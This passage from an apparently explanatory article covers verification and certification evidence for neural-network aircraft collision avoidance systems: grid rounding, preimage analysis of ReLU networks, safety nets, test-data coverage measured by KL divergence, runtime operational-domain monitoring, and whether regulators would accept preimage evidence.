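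Christensen and colleagues round each state to the nearest grid point before passing it to the network, so the network never receives points such as x = 5. A sweep of the grid then checks every input the network can receive, and is simpler than any preimage method. Running the sweep on the flight computer would also test the actual floating-point code. At the speeds they measured on a workstation processor, the sweep would take under a minute for HCAS and about half an hour for VCAS.

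Rounding introduces its own error, however. Neighbouring bearings on the HCAS grid are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a range of 7,000 feet, that moves the intruder's assumed position by about 550 feet, more than the 500 feet that define a near mid-air collision. The original ACAS X interpolates between grid points instead. In the example with scores of −3 and +1, the rounded system turns right between 5 and 7.5, where the interpolating system would turn left. Christensen and colleagues therefore guarantee 100% agreement with the table's entries, which is weaker than agreement with the system that flies.

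If the network receives unrounded inputs, the method must cover the whole interval. The box check used by Damour and colleagues would show that "strong right" can occur between 0 and 10, although it occurs at neither corner, and would store the entire box as an exception. A preimage is more precise. Where only the first ReLU is on, the condition x − 4 − ½ ≥ 0 gives x ≥ 4.5. Where the first two are on, 6 − x − ½ ≥ 0 gives x ≤ 5.5. The exception is therefore the interval from 4.5 to 5.5, a tenth of the box.

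Preimages could also tighten the box check where the corners disagree. If one corner of a box has "strong left" and another "strong right", the check accepts either advisory anywhere in the box. The preimages would show where in the box the network switches between advisories, and an engineer could compare that boundary with the interpolated scores. Nobody has published a safety net with exceptions computed this way. Such a safety net would need an exact or over-approximated preimage for every network, and a check module fast enough to search the polyhedra in flight.

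Agreement with the table also supports a safety claim only to the extent that the table is safe. Irfan and colleagues proved that a set of drone networks was safe with small turn-rate errors, but the same proof failed for the table the networks imitated. A safety net would have replaced some of those networks' advisories with the table's.

### Testing and monitoring alongside a preimage

Preimages don't account for how often each situation occurs, so test data still matter. EASA asks for data that are complete, covering the operational design domain and combinations of its parameters, and representative, following the expected distribution. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* applies a method for the second requirement to 1.97 million recorded states each for HCAS and VCAS.

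The method divides each input's range into bins and compares the share of data in each bin with a target share. One of its measures, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

Σ P(i) ln(P(i)/Q(i))

where P(i) is the target share of bin i and Q(i) the observed share. If the target is half the data in each of two bins, but the data split 90% to 10%, the divergence is 0.51. The method treats anything from 0.5 upwards as a failure.

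For relative altitude in VCAS, the data reached almost 90% of the bins but had a divergence of 1.04, because most points lay within 500 feet of the ownship's altitude. Relative heading in HCAS reached 95% of the bins but failed on both measures. A test set can thus cover nearly all of a range and still be a poor guide to how the system will perform in service. The targets came from expert judgement, not flight data, and the method checks one input at a time, so it could miss an unusual combination of bearing and heading.

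Engineers could use coverage data to decide how much weight to give each part of a preimage, and use the preimage's polyhedra to choose tests, such as one input from each polyhedron. For a ReLU network, testing this way would be a more meaningful form of structural coverage than running each line of code.

Runtime monitoring deals with a different risk, that the aircraft leaves the conditions for which the evidence holds. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, construct a membership test from recorded states. Each recorded state x₍ᵢ₎ has a bell-shaped function αᵢ that equals 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. The combined membership of a new state x is

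α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

and the state counts as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a set threshold. If two recorded states contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the others nothing, the membership is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. They argue that polytopes suit domains defined by experts but cannot follow curved relations between inputs, and that a convex hull around the data may include conditions outside the true domain.

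A proof based on polyhedra would have to cover this curved region with polytopes, which is possible if they extend slightly beyond it. The monitor then checks a premise of the proof during flight. It needs a fallback to hand control to when the premise fails, and it will not detect a wrong sensor reading that looks ordinary.

### Whether a regulator would accept the evidence

Preimages are likely to gain some acceptance as certification evidence. Aviation standards already let a sound proof replace certain tests, and the FAA is looking for evidence about the finished network, including signs of unintended behaviour. For a small network, a complete preimage addresses both needs, and a reviewer can check a single polyhedron with ordinary algebra. The first approvals will also involve less critical functions, where an applicant can use a preimage to supplement conventional tests.

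The reasons for doubt are mostly practical. Neither regulator has said how much testing a preimage could replace, and exact methods have not yet produced a complete map of a full-size collision avoidance network. The applicant would also have to bound the rounding error, qualify or check the tool, and defend the requirements.

Safety nets are an alternative to preimages for the same role, and the argument for them is much simpler. Christensen and colleagues map their safety net to specific EASA objectives, including verification against requirements and a limit on generalisation error, which they set at zero because they check every grid point. This mapping is their own interpretation and depends on EASA accepting the rounded table as the specification. But a reviewer can understand an exhaustive comparison in a few minutes and can repeat it.

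No preimage study of collision avoidance networks reports that an applicant has submitted a preimage to a regulator as evidence. Companies rarely publish their certification files, so there may have been unreported attempts. In the best-known public case, Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude network, the published account of the evidence covers the design, the operational domain, the data and the test results. Preimages seem most likely to appear first in a similar case, as supporting analysis for a low-criticality network that has few inputs and must work between the grid points of its table.
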